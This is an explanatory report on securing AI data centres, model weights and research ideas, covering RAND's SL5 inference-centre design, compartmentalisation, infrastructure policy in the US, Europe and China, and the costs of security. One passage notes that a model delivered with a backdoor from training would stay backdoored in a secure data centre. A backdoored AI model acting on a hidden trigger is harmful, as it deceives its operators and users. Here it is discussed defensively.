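*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) suggests starting with the losses an operator can't accept and designing the site to prevent them. The usual approach is instead to list threats and add a control for each. Starting with losses suits power and cooling well, since a site that can survive a sudden loss of cooling is better protected whether the cause is a hacker or a broken pump.

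Backups have to be kept out of an intruder's reach, and staff have to practise restoring them. The American Security Project also recommends duplicating whole data centres, including the AI hardware, and spreading important work over sites hundreds of miles apart. It estimates the extra investment needed by 2030 at $500 billion or more for AI computing and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. By these figures, guarding sites costs far less than having enough spare capacity to withstand the loss of one.

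A training job is harder to protect when it runs across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson note that the links between sites give attackers another place to intercept traffic. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each weight enclave within one building and requiring staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. Chips in an ordinary run exchange updates every few seconds, but under this rule, distant sites might be limited to one exchange a day. They acknowledge in their draft that this might make training across sites impossible.

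### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a building designed from the start for running trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes to control traffic between them. Its most important components would have as few features as possible, and engineers would prove mathematically that those components behave as specified.

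RAND says that builders could use proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The change is limited because the new design covers only inference, which is easier to isolate than training and research, where staff constantly change the code. Users would also have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted access to the building. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and advises starting on detailed design and prototypes.

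The design protects against theft and tampering but doesn't guarantee that the service will keep running during an attack. It also can't repair a model that was corrupted in training. If the developer delivered a model with a backdoor, the data centre would protect the model but wouldn't remove the backdoor.

### Protecting ideas

Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of progress could train an equivalent model with about an eighth of the computing.

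They identify 44 ways in which an idea could leak, including conference talks and casual conversation, and define five security levels to match those for model weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what they need to know. The first two levels require ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules about who may see which information and a programme to detect malicious insiders. The top two could involve shielded offices, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

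Compartments also make a saboteur's reconnaissance harder, because no single employee could describe the whole training system. But they might help a saboteur who had already got in, since an engineer who knows only one part of the system is less likely to notice a problem in another.

A company can protect some assets more strongly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that aims to protect its weights at the fourth level and its ideas at the second. They caution that stolen weights can reveal some of the ideas used to make them.

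### What governments have adopted

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, each with a federal agency responsible for its security. AI was not one of them as of August 2026, when *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the president to add it. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge.

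Under CISA's test, a new critical infrastructure sector has to provide a common function, be so important that disruption would be debilitating, face risks that existing rules don't manage, and benefit from closer coordination. ARI argues that AI qualifies. Designation would give AI companies a lead agency and a formal way to work with it, but it would not make them secure. Volt Typhoon got into energy, water and transport organisations, whose sectors were already designated. RAND concluded in 2024 that the requirements and resources for critical infrastructure were not enough for consistent security against foreign states.

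The wider system for protecting infrastructure has also been weaker than usual. The Trump administration scrapped the main framework for cooperation between government and infrastructure companies in 2025 and proposed a replacement in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). That October, CISA published a strategic plan that emphasised supply chains but mentioned AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (3 December 2026) that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

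IAPS found that most AI companies did not have to report cyber incidents. A 2022 law requires reports from critical infrastructure operators, and IAPS wants its implementing rule to cover AI data centres. California has required large AI developers to report some incidents since January 2026, but they must report theft or alteration of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. A rival state could therefore steal a model or ruin a training run without the developer having to report it under California's rules.

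Governments can also warn companies about particular attackers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a dedicated centre where AI developers and national security agencies would exchange such warnings. A 2015 law protects American companies from lawsuits when they share technical information about threats. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then renewed it only until 30 September 2026. Companies are likely to share less if they don't know whether the protection will last.

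*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks next steps with help from more than 20 experts. It rates a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as most important, because the United States had not said how it would respond to an attack on a private AI company. Better information sharing comes second. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells some of the testing and auditing the paper recommends.

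IAPS recommends that the US government identify which Chinese components AI data centres depend on and then move their production to more trusted countries. American companies were still regularly buying such parts from China in June 2026, according to American Security Project. A sudden ban would reduce the risk of backdoors but could leave operators without spare parts, one of the harms it would be meant to prevent.

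Europe has gone further in some respects. Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives operators priority access to its security agencies. An EU directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to give an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The accompanying code of practice sets defence against non-state attackers and insiders as the minimum, which is again closer to SL3 than to SL5.

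### How China protects its own

Like RAND, China grades computer systems on a five-level scale, but it bases the grade on how much harm a failure would do rather than on the attacker. A 2021 regulation adds stricter duties for operators of "critical information infrastructure", including background checks on important security staff and a preference for trusted suppliers. Since November 2025, these operators have also had to report serious incidents within an hour. China doesn't publish a list of the systems covered, so outsiders can't tell which AI data centres are included.

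Chinese policy on foreign hardware is stricter than American policy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign ones. This reduces the risk of a hidden American off-switch, but the Chinese chips are less capable. The Wall Street Journal reported earlier that year that China had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because it feared they would reveal secrets. RAND describes similar travel limits as a measure for its highest security levels. These policies don't show how well Chinese AI companies are protected in practice.

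### What security costs

Strong security slows research. Under the draft SL5 standard, engineers couldn't write and test code interactively inside a weight enclave. They would have to test and sign each program elsewhere first, which might turn a ten-minute experiment into a day's work. Compartments also stop researchers from learning each other's results. If a rival accepted fewer restrictions, it might catch up without stealing anything. That is one reason the task force wants developers to prepare for SL5 now but switch it on only when they need it.

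Help from the government would make companies more dependent on it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how much power Washington already has. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. It restored the models on 1 July. The order wasn't a condition of security assistance, but a company that relied on the government for vetting and intelligence would find it even harder to refuse such a demand.

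Smaller firms may not be able to afford the higher levels. For example, a security programme that cost $500 million a year would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion, but more than the entire revenue of one that earned $200 million. A rule that required SL4 from everyone could therefore leave only a few very large developers. Without such a rule, attackers can target less secure firms, including those that supply the large ones. At SL3, RAND would have suppliers match the security of the company they serve, which moves the cost to the suppliers without reducing it.

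Strong security can also alarm a rival, which is why supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) advise against drastic protection. Developers might be able to ease the alarm by letting outsiders verify some facts about their work while keeping their weights secret. Remote attestation could in principle help, because it lets a chip prove which approved program it is running without revealing the model. Nobody has shown that this would satisfy a rival government. China would have to trust that an American-designed chip's reports were accurate, and it already suspects such chips of containing backdoors.
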